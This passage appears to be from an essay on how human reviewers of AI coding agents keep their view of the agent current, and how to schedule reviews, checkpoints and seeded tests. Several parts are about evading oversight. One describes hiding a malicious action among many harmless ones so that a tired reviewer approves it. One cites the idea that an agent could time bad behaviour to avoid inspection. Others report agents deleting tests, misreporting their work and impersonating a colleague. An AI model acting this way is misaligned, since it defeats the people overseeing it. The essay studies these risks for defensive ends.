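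Twelve weekly averages are far too few for the regression to estimate the updating rate on its own. In the ten-reviewer example, the slope should be 2.33, but the average revision shrinks from 1.8 points in the first week to below 0.5 by the fifth, so nearly all the information comes from the first few weeks. With 50 audited tasks a week, random variation in the audit alone gives the slope a standard error of about 2.1. The 95% interval then runs from roughly −2 to 7, which is consistent both with reviewers who are always up to date and with reviewers who update only one week in eight. Even with 500 audited tasks a week, the range for the updating rate would still be about 0.2 to 0.5. Coibion and Gorodnichenko had four decades of quarterly surveys, and the standard error of their slope was still 0.50.

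### How precise the estimate would be

Individual answers are much more informative. Forty reviewers over 12 weeks give 480 chances to update. If the true rate is 0.3 and the observations are independent, the standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 480) = 0.021

A reviewer's twelve weeks won't be independent, because some people update more readily than others. With a correlation of 0.2 between weeks for the same reviewer, the variance is 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.2 = 3.2 times as large, and the standard error rises to 0.021 × √3.2, or about 0.037.

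The mean wait is again 3.3 weeks. Its standard error is the standard error of the rate divided by the rate squared, 0.037/0.09, or about 0.4 weeks.

| Reviewers | Weeks | Correlation | Standard error of the rate | Standard error of the mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.2 weeks |
| 40 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.037 | 0.4 weeks |
| 40 | 24 | 0.2 | 0.035 | 0.4 weeks |
| 80 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.3 weeks |

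Doubling the length of the study would barely help, so any extra money should go on recruiting more reviewers.

These figures assume that every week brings enough evidence to visibly change an up-to-date reviewer's answer. If the agent changed once and then stayed the same, each reviewer would provide only one useful number, the time they took to respond. With forty reviewers, the standard error would be 0.3 × √(0.7/40), or 0.040, if they all had the same updating rate. That is only slightly larger than the clustered figure, but the estimate would depend on a single change, to which people may respond unusually quickly or slowly.

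### When the study changes the reviewers

Asking reviewers a weekly question reminds them that the agent might have changed. In Kim and Binder (2023), *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, households that repeatedly took part in a survey had lower and less uncertain inflation expectations, especially if they had been very uncertain at first. They may have looked up information between surveys because they expected more questions.

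The direction of such effects is hard to predict, as studies of diarrhoea in small children show. According to the review *The impact of diarrhoea measurement methods for under 5s*, Zwane and colleagues found rates 7% to 15% lower when they surveyed families every fortnight instead of every six months. But in the trial *Effectiveness of SMS messaging for diarrhoea measurement*, daily questions gave a rate of 51.2%, compared with 21.9% for fortnightly ones. Forgetting probably explains some of the trial's gap, but the conflicting results mean that researchers can't subtract a standard correction for asking.

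A better remedy is to randomise how often people are asked. Besides the 40 weekly reviewers, the study could include a group who answer every four weeks and a group who never answer. If the weekly rate is 0.3 and asking has no effect, about 76% of the four-weekly group (1 − 0.7⁴) should have updated by their first follow-up. A clearly lower share than in the weekly group over the same four weeks would suggest that the questions themselves prompt people to update.

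Researchers can still compare reviewers who are asked questions with those who aren't by using access records, which show how often each reviewer opens logs. Crossley et al. (2017) used this approach in the Netherlands. They randomly assigned some members of a survey panel to answer questions about retirement needs, then used administrative data to measure the effect on saving. Suppose weekly questions raise the share of reviewers who open a log each week from 30% to 40%. A comparison of 20 reviewers with 20 others would probably miss this, because the standard error of the difference would be nearly 8 points (again assuming a correlation of 0.2). With 40 reviewers who are asked and 200 who aren't, the standard error falls to about 4 points. The 200 add little to the cost, since they only have to let the researchers see their access records.

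The reward can have an even larger effect. *Incentive-Driven Inattention* (Giacomini, Gaglianone and colleagues, 2019) studied Brazilian forecasters who could revise their inflation forecasts on any day. Once a month, the central bank ranked them by the accuracy of the forecast they had in place on a fixed day. About 10% revised on an ordinary day, but 42% did on the contest day. Official data closely related to the figure they were forecasting came out the next day, yet the share revising was no higher than usual, and almost nobody who had revised for the contest did so again.

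A study that offered reviewers a prize every Friday could therefore measure an updating rate that the prize had created. Paying for a randomly chosen week removes the deadline, but reviewers still have a general incentive to look. To measure the effect of that incentive, the researchers can give some reviewers a flat fee, as Drobot and colleagues did, with the same expected earnings in every group. In their clearest comparison, participants with a reward for accuracy moved about three times as far towards the central bank's forecast as those without one. Yet in a second survey, rewarded participants reported only slightly more searching for information, so the reward seems mainly to have made people think more carefully about their answers. Researchers can check whether the same is true of reviewers by counting the logs each group opens. If both groups open equally many, the reward has probably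 improved the answers without changing how people oversee the agent.

### Rounded answers and different reviewers

Rounding can exaggerate updates as well as hide them. A reviewer who moves from 2% to 8% but rounds to the nearest 5 would answer 0% and then 10%.

Asking for the number of defects per 1,000 tasks would encourage finer answers, and Drobot and colleagues found that people rounded less when accuracy earned them money. The analysis can account for any remaining rounding with a model like the one Biswas and colleagues propose, which has a separate layer for how people turn a private belief into a reported number. Under such a model, "5%" from someone who always answers in multiples of 5 means anything from 2.5% to 7.5%. The researchers should also repeat the analysis with several thresholds for how large a change must be to count as a move.

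The average updating rate can mislead when reviewers differ. *Attention to the Macroeconomy* (Link, Peichl and colleagues, 2025) found large and lasting differences in how closely households and firms followed the economy, and the more attentive ones adjusted their inflation expectations more often. Suppose half of the reviewers update with a probability of 0.5 a week and the other half with a probability of 0.1. The average rate is still 0.3, and these differences alone produce a correlation of about 0.2 between whether a reviewer updates in one week and whether the same reviewer updates in another. The two groups wait an average of two weeks and ten weeks, so the mean wait across reviewers is six weeks, rather than the 3.3 weeks implied by the average rate.

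*Uncovering attention heterogeneity* (Boccanfuso and Neri, 2025) addresses this with a mixture model, which sorts survey forecasts into groups by how attentive the forecasters appear. It found that ignoring differences between people leads to overestimates of average attention. In the example, twelve weeks would be enough to tell the two kinds of reviewer apart. If the researchers classified anyone with three or fewer updates as slow, they would misclassify about 7% of the fast reviewers and 3% of the slow ones. Real reviewers won't fall so neatly into two groups, but the study should at least report how many hardly ever update, since they could be responsible for most of the risk.

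### Errors in the audit and rare failures

Auditors miss defects too. If they catch 70% of them, a rise in the defect rate from 2% to 8% would be measured as a rise from 1.4% to 5.6%. A reviewer who moved by the true 6 points would then appear to have overreacted by more than 40%. The estimated chance of moving would be less distorted, because missed defects don't alter the date of the change.

The researchers can measure the auditors' catch rate by slipping known defects into the sample. If the auditors find 70% of those, dividing the observed defect rate of 5.6% by 0.7 gives the true rate of 8%. This works only if the known defects are as hard to find as the real ones. The researchers can also have a second auditor check the same sample. If one auditor finds 20 defects, the other finds 18, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 18/12 = 30. That estimate is too low if both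 auditors miss the same subtle defects.

Rare disasters are harder to study. If an agent causes serious harm once in 1,000 tasks and a new model makes this four times as likely, an audit of 1,000 tasks would find about one case before the change and four after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers could instead ask about a more common related event, such as the agent going beyond its instructions, and use seeded tests for the dangerous actions themselves. Neither substitute is perfect. An updating rate for common defects may not apply to a catastrophe, since forecasters responded very differently to the attacks of September 2001 than to the start of an ordinary recession.

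### Tests that damage trust

A planted defect makes the agent look worse than it is. Reviewers who later learn of the test may feel that their employer tricked them, or may dismiss a real failure as another test. The second reaction is more dangerous because it could outlast the study.

The researchers should ask for consent at the start and explain that some weeks may include harmless planted work, without giving dates. At the end, they should tell each reviewer which defects were planted and what the agent's own failure rate was. They should also keep planted defects away from work where a false alarm could delay something urgent. The warning may make reviewers more watchful, so it would help to compare how often they open logs before and after they receive it. Including a randomly chosen group with no planted defects would show whether the defects had changed how people reviewed the agent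 afterwards.

### What existing logs could provide

A study could partly estimate the updating rate without surveying reviewers, by using an employer's access records. If 25% of reviewers open any of the agent's work in a given week, at most 25% can update that week from reading it, though others may hear about a failure from colleagues. Public GitHub data don't include such records.

An employer could also count how many reviewers change their behaviour in each week after a model release, for example by asking for more corrections or requiring approval for more actions. Reviewers whose agents did not change could serve as a comparison. But to treat these changes as updates, the employer has to assume that people act differently when, and only when, their belief has changed. That is a strong assumption, because a belief can change too little to affect behaviour, and a reviewer will correct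 a worse agent more often even if their opinion of it stays the same.

The proposed panel could replace that assumption with a weaker one. Let s be the share of belief updates that come with a visible change in behaviour, and f the share of weeks without an update in which behaviour changes anyway. The panel measures both. If u is the updating rate among a much larger group of reviewers, the share of them who change their behaviour in a week is us + (1 − u)f, so

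u = (share who change their behaviour − f) / (s − f)

If s = 40%, f = 5% and 15.5% of the larger group change their behaviour each week, then u = (0.155 − 0.05)/(0.40 − 0.05) = 0.3. The employer would need to assume only that people outside the panel act on their beliefs in the same way as people inside it. If s were close to f, the employer could infer almost nothing about belief from behaviour, however many logs it had.

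## What the estimates imply for review schedules

An employer that has measured its reviewers' updating rate must then decide how often they should review the agent. More frequent reviews keep the reviewers' views up to date but take time from other work. Long before AI agents existed, engineers studied this problem for people who supervise automatic machinery.

### The best interval

In *Strategy for Optimum Acquisition of Information*, Sheridan (2006) explains the principle with a system that runs normally 93% of the time and otherwise has one of three failures. An operator who always knows the system's state can respond correctly and loses nothing. An operator who knows only the probabilities does best with a cautious all-purpose action, which loses 5.25 units on average. Finding out the state is therefore worth up to 5.25 units. But information goes out of date, so a supervisor has to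 keep checking. Sheridan (1970) worked out how often to check an automatic process, given how fast uncertainty grows after each check and how much each check takes away from the payoff.

Ricardo Reis applied a similar trade-off to firms in 2006. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) describes his producers as choosing how often to acquire and process information, then doing so on a regular schedule.

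A simple version for overseers needs three quantities. The agent's failure rate drifts at random with variance σ² a week, each unit of variance in the reviewer's error costs a per week, and a review costs K. After a review that brings the reviewer fully up to date, the variance of their error grows from zero by σ² a week. With T weeks between reviews it averages σ²T/2, so the total weekly cost is

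K/T + aσ²T/2

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

T = √(2K/(aσ²))

If a review takes one hour (K = 1) and each week of drift adds half an hour to the weekly time lost to mistakes (aσ² = 0.5), the best interval between reviews is two weeks. Reviews and mistakes then take up a total of one hour a week on average, split equally between them.

The same rule works when a new model makes the failure rate jump instead of drift. Suppose the supplier changes the agent once every ten weeks on average, each change is equally likely to make it better or worse, and each results in a loss of five hours a week until the reviewer finds out. Then aσ² is again 5/10 = 0.5.

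If a review updates the reviewer only with probability u, then at any given moment the last (1 − u)/u reviews, on average, have failed. The average age of the reviewer's information is T(1 − u)/u + T/2, or T(1/u − 1/2), and the best interval becomes

T = √(K/(aσ²(1/u − 1/2)))

| Updating rate per review | Best interval | Weekly cost at that interval | Weekly cost with a review every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
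| 1 | 2 weeks | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 0.6 | 1.31 weeks | 1.53 hours | 1.67 hours |
| 0.3 | 0.84 weeks | 2.38 hours | 3.33 hours |
| 0.1 | 0.46 weeks | 4.36 hours | 10 hours |

Reviewers who update less often should review more often, but improving the reviews helps more. Doubling u from 0.3 to 0.6 and keeping the two-week interval reduces the loss to 1.67 hours, which no schedule can achieve at u = 0.3. With the best interval in each case, doubling u would be worthwhile even if it made every review 2.4 times as long.

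The employer doesn't need a precise estimate of u. If it believes u is 0.6 when the true rate is 0.3, it will schedule reviews every 1.3 weeks instead of every 0.84, and total cost will be only about 10% above the minimum. The proposed study would easily be accurate enough for this purpose.

The formula counts K for every scheduled review, whether or not it produces an update. This is correct when a reviewer reads the log and learns nothing, but a reviewer who skips the review saves the hour. If skipping is the only reason u is 0.3, the best planned interval falls to just under half a week, with a total cost of 1.3 hours a week. Ensuring a review every two weeks would reduce that to one hour a week.

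Weak updates call for a longer interval between reviews than rare updates do, even when both produce the same average belief. If every review closes 30% of the gap, it leaves 70% of the gap and therefore 49% of the squared gap. Replacing u with 0.51, the share of the squared gap that each review removes, gives an interval of 1.17 weeks rather than 0.84. An employer that had only Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression slope, which is the same in both cases, would not know which interval to choose.

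That calculation assumes that reviewers read the same amount at each review, however often they review. Splitting a fixed amount of reading into more sessions does not help, because a reviewer who pools 50 new tasks with the old record reaches the same estimate whether they read the 50 in one sitting or in five.

The formula depends on how fast the agent changes but not on how often it fails. A long record without failures justifies longer intervals between reviews only if it also shows that the agent rarely changes. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* reached a similar conclusion about a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The best sampling strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was.

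The rule does not always apply, because uncertainty can stop growing. Sheridan points out that old information eventually becomes no better than knowing the long-run probabilities. If the agent's failure rate tends to return to a long-run average, a reviewer can rely on that average and never check. In the example with u = 1, this policy has the smallest total loss if relying on the average loses less than about 0.71 hours a week.

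### When people choose for themselves

Many overseers set their own schedule. *Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972) reports an early experiment in which people predicted a randomly fluctuating signal and decided how long to wait before sampling it again. They were penalized for each sample and for the squared error of their predictions. Participants tended to avoid long intervals even when these were optimal. Dean and Neligh's participants likewise kept looking when, according to the theory, they should have stopped.

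Reliable automation may have a different effect. In the flight simulation, participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently, relative to the best strategy. An agent that rarely fails is more like that automation than like a constantly fluctuating signal, so Sheridan and Rouse's result is not a good reason to expect overseers to check too often.

Shrestha and colleagues let people choose u, their probability of updating. As in the sticky-information model, those who update learn the true state. People raise u until the cost of raising it further equals the resulting reduction in expected losses. This often happens before u reaches 1, so a low updating rate does not prove negligence.

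How often reviewers choose to review depends on how much of the harm from their own mistakes they bear. A reviewer who bears only a tenth of it would act as if a were a tenth of its true value. In the two-week example, they would review every 6.3 weeks, and the total cost to everyone would rise by 74%. If they bore half the harm, they would review every 2.8 weeks, and the total cost would rise by only 6%. Making reviewers bear half the harm therefore achieves most of the benefit of making them bear all of it.

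Reviewing less often because team members agree is also risky. Shrestha and colleagues show that when a quantity tends to return to its long-run average, people with old information all predict values near that average, so they agree even though none of them knows much. In their simulation, the quantity keeps 85% of its distance from the average each period. At that rate, making two people's information ten periods older reduces the expected squared difference between their forecasts by 96%, while both become more uncertain. This "stale consensus" doesn't occur if the quantity drifts without returning to an average. An employer seldom knows which kind of change to expect, so it should check when reviewers last opened the log rather than whether they agree.

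### Too many reviews

All of these calculations treat u as fixed, but reviewers with more reviews to do may pay less attention to each. If f is the number of reviews a week, the number of useful updates is f × u(f). An extra review adds to that number only if u falls by a smaller percentage than f rises. A purely illustrative example of such a decline is u = 0.6 − 0.06f.

| Reviews a week | Updating rate | Useful updates a week | Average age of information |
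|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.35 weeks |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.79 weeks |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.57 weeks |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.98 weeks |

Eight reviews a week produce no more useful updates than two, and take four times as long. With eight, the reviewer's information is also older on average, because the useful updates come at less regular intervals. Five reviews a week produce the most useful updates, but the best number is lower because each review takes time.

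In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates a similar effect for permission prompts. Turan collected 125 actions by coding agents, most of them hard to judge, and labelled each as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Software scored their risk and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. This reviewer judged everything correctly up to a certain number of reviews, after which its reliability fell by 2 percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%.

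Safety rises and then falls as the share of actions sent for review increases. When the reviewer could handle 25 reviews before tiring, the best threshold sent 64% of actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. With a capacity of 50, the best threshold sent 72% for review and let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when every action was sent.

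Turan acknowledges that the fatigue curve is an assumption and that the inverted U follows directly from it. The simulation had no human participants, so it shows only that extra reviews could make an agent less safe. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but those figures compare different people, so they can't be used to estimate the fatigue curve.

The simulation still shows how the harm would arise. Each review's reliability depends on how many came before it, so reviewing harmless actions first makes the reviewer less reliable when dangerous ones appear. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding harmless ones at the end would waste time but let no more dangerous actions through. Permission prompts can't be reordered this way because they appear as the agent acts. Someone reviewing finished work or logs can start with the riskiest items,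 although this would help less if the tiredness lasted into the next day.

An attacker could use the same mechanism by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation of a reviewer with a capacity of 25, fewer prompts delayed such an attack but didn't prevent it. When the software sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it sent only 26%, the attack always failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. By 250, it succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy.

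### Fixed dates, random dates and triggers

An employer also has to choose what prompts a review. The four options below work differently depending on whether reviewers update rarely or weakly.

| What prompts a review | If updates are rare | If updates are weak | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Works well if somebody makes sure the review happens | Helps only if reviewers read more in total | Changes between dates, until the next review |
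| A random date | Leaves views slightly older, but is hard to prepare for | Same as a fixed date | Changes during a long gap |
| A new model or tool | Gives reviewers a reason to look | Tells reviewers to discount old evidence, so they update further | Unannounced changes and new kinds of task |
| Unusual behaviour | Gives a strong reason to look | Can make reviewers overreact if they see only the worst cases | Failures that look normal |

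For a given number of reviews, fixed dates keep information freshest. If every review produces a full update and reviews are T apart on average, the average age of the information is T/2 with fixed dates and T with completely random ones, because much of the time falls within the long gaps that random dates leave. *Monetary Shocks in Models with Inattentive Producers* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2014) reports a similar result for firms that must pay to observe the economy. In its model, monetary shocks have large real effects only if the time between observations is long, highly variable or both.

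The difference between fixed and random review dates matters less when people update rarely, because failed reviews already make the updates irregular. At u = 0.3, the average age is 2.83T with fixed dates and 3.33T with random ones.

Random dates help because nobody can prepare for them. The Brazilian forecasters studied by Giacomini and colleagues revised mostly on the day of the contest, and reviewers might likewise look carefully only before a known date. Mitchell and colleagues write that an agent that can predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could time its problematic behaviour to avoid detection.

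A good compromise is to hold one review on a randomly chosen day in each fortnight. The average age of the information is then 0.58T, almost as low as with fixed dates. After that review, though, everyone knows there won't be another until the next fortnight, so occasional surprise reviews would help.

A change of model, tools or permissions is an obvious time for a review. Knowing about the change can also make reviewers more responsive to the same evidence, because they give less weight to the old record. But a review on the day a new model is released is too early, because the model hasn't done any work yet. If it fails on 8% of tasks, a reviewer has to inspect 36 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

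Reviews timed to planned changes miss changes that nobody announces, such as the bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning in March 2026. They also miss cases where the agent stays the same but its user gives it unfamiliar work.

Reviews triggered by unusual behaviour can catch some of those changes. They also suit people who update rarely, since forecasters and households were both more likely to update when the evidence was striking. But many failures produce no warning. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents, and found that an agent, tool or automated check had detected a problem in only 31% of them. Reviews triggered only by those warnings would have missed the other 69%.

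Better triggers are possible, because in 72% of the runs the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, though usually no agent acted on it. A separate program that read this evidence could raise many more alarms. All of these runs failed, so they don't show how many false alarms it would also raise. Some failures had nothing to do with the agents' own behaviour. In 26 of the 58 runs in one collection, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

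Repeated failures are easier to detect than a single one. If each had an independent 31% chance of raising an alarm, six failures would raise at least one alarm 89% of the time. But the chances are not independent if an agent keeps making the same hard-to-notice mistake, which may never raise an alarm.

Triggers therefore reduce the need for calendar reviews without removing it. If they caught 70% of the agent's changes immediately, calendar reviews would have to cover only the other 30%. In the example with u = 1, the best interval would grow from 2 weeks to about 3.7 weeks.

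The interval can also change over time. *Determining the most appropiate [sic] sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986), a thesis on quality control, derives the best sampling interval from the current rate of disturbances and proposes a procedure for switching between intervals. By the square-root rule, reviewers should halve the interval if a supplier begins changing its agent four times as often and the changes stay the same size.

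### Checks in the middle of a task

A similar trade-off arises within a single task. In a preliminary study reported in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), seven of eight people were dissatisfied with checking an agent's work only at the end. When they found a mistake, they typically went back through the steps to locate the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from that point.

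Zhou and colleagues built a model that adds up the expected time for all of this and works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints that minimize the total. If an agent gets each of eight steps right 87.5% of the time, it completes the whole task correctly only 34% of the time (0.875^8), but it has a 59% chance of being right after four steps. A check at that point also limits any search or redo to four steps at a time.

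In a test of the model, 48 participants supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant tried both the model's checkpoints and a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Nearly all of the benefit came from catching early errors. The checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

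The experiment compared its schedule only with a check at the end, so a single check halfway through might have worked as well. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, which gave people much more reason to look than most overseers have. The experiment measured time and preferences, so it doesn't show whether the checks changed anyone's view of the agent.

The model also needs an estimate of the agent's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with benchmark results and adjusting the estimate after each success or failure. If the software gave the benchmark too much weight, its estimate would lag after a change to the agent's model, as a reviewer's does. The software would then schedule too few checks when users most needed them.

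Users may not want as many checks as an accurate estimate implies. Many participants considered shopping trivial and expected few checks, although the shopping agent was the least reliable per step of the three. People who choose how often an agent asks them for confirmation could likewise base that setting on an outdated view of the agent.

### Rotation, change summaries and seeded tests

Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to keep overseers attentive, including enforced breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks and planted errors. They draw on research into other kinds of automation, but don't test the proposals on people who oversee agents.

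Rotating reviewers could help when some of them rarely update. Suppose again that half of the reviewers have a 0.5 probability of updating each week and the other half have a 0.1 probability. If one randomly chosen reviewer oversees an agent for five weeks, the chance that they never update is 31%. If a different randomly chosen reviewer takes over each week, the chance that none of the five updates is only 17% (0.7^5). Rotation reduces the risk without making anyone more attentive, because no agent stays with the same slow reviewer for more than a week.

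This works only if reviewers pass on what they find. A reviewer who discovers that the agent deletes tests may change projects without telling anyone, and one who never looked may tell their successor that the agent is fine. New reviewers also have to learn how the agent normally behaves, and in Barilla's model people with vague initial knowledge may never start looking. It would be safest for a new reviewer to inspect some recent work before hearing the previous reviewer's opinion.

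A change summary shows what is different since the last review, such as a new model, added permissions, deleted tests or a rise in failures. It should help most when updates are weak, since these reviewers already look but don't get enough from what they see. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that the agent finish a unit of work and then present all its changes together. Zhou and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect support. With intermediate checkpoints, each check took 38% less time because people had to consider only the steps since the last checkpoint. But faster checks are not necessarily more accurate, and in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study a clearer display made people more confident in answers they had wrongly accepted.

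A summary that compares each week only with the last would also hide gradual change. If the failure rate rises by half a point a week, it goes from 2% to 8% in twelve weeks. In a weekly sample of 50 tasks, each weekly rise adds only a quarter of a failure on average, which is too little to notice. The summary should therefore also compare the latest results with a fixed starting point. It should come from the logs rather than the agent's account, because agents sometimes misreport what they did.

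Seeded tests have the most evidence behind them, but that evidence is for measuring attention, not improving it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. A single miss is too little evidence to act on, since a reviewer who catches 60% of planted errors misses any given one 40% of the time and two in a row 16% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge reviewers' performance.

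In theory, seeded tests could also get people out of the inattention trap. The reviewers in the earlier example stopped reading finished tasks when they believed fewer than 3.2% were faulty. If they believed the agent's own rate was 2%, planting faults in another 2% of tasks would make reading worthwhile again, as long as missing a planted fault mattered to them as much as missing a real one. They would then find real faults too. But the employer would be paying for a lot of extra reading, and no study has tested whether the reading habit lasts or whether people start to assume that every fault is a test.

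### What people review when software approves actions

When software approves single actions, as in Claude Code's auto mode, people can spend their time on problems that no single action reveals. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Blocking the renaming would have prevented part of the damage. But waiting isn't dangerous, so a check of each later message on its own might have found nothing wrong. Somebody who read the whole record would have seen that the task had gone wrong.

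A person also needs to review the goal, permissions and plan. In 13 of the 95 failed runs, the error arose while the task's goals and limits were being set, and in another 24 it arose when an agent chose a plan or a next step. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy, so returning the agent to an earlier state would only have made it repeat the mistake.

People also have to decide how cautious the software should be. Turan had an AI model judge the 125 actions as three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. The reviewers were simulated, but the example shows that the right threshold depends partly on how much risk an organisation will accept. Zhou and colleagues suggest that some high-stakes actions should always require a person's confirmation, however accurate the agent seems.

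The software can also get worse, or fall behind as the agent changes, so people need to review its decisions. They have to read actions the software allowed, because a list of blocked actions doesn't show what it missed. If one in 1,000 allowed actions is harmful, a person who reads 50 at random each week will find one about every 20 weeks. It makes more sense to concentrate on actions that are hard to undo, tools the agent has just started using, and tasks whose results turned out to be wrong. A small random sample is still necessary, because otherwise reviewers would see only the kinds of failure they already expected.

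Having people review whole tasks instead of single actions could cut their decisions from hundreds a week to a few. If attention does fall with load, each review would be more likely to change the reviewer's mind. But each would also take much longer than answering a prompt, and employers might be tempted to count all the time saved on prompts as a productivity gain.
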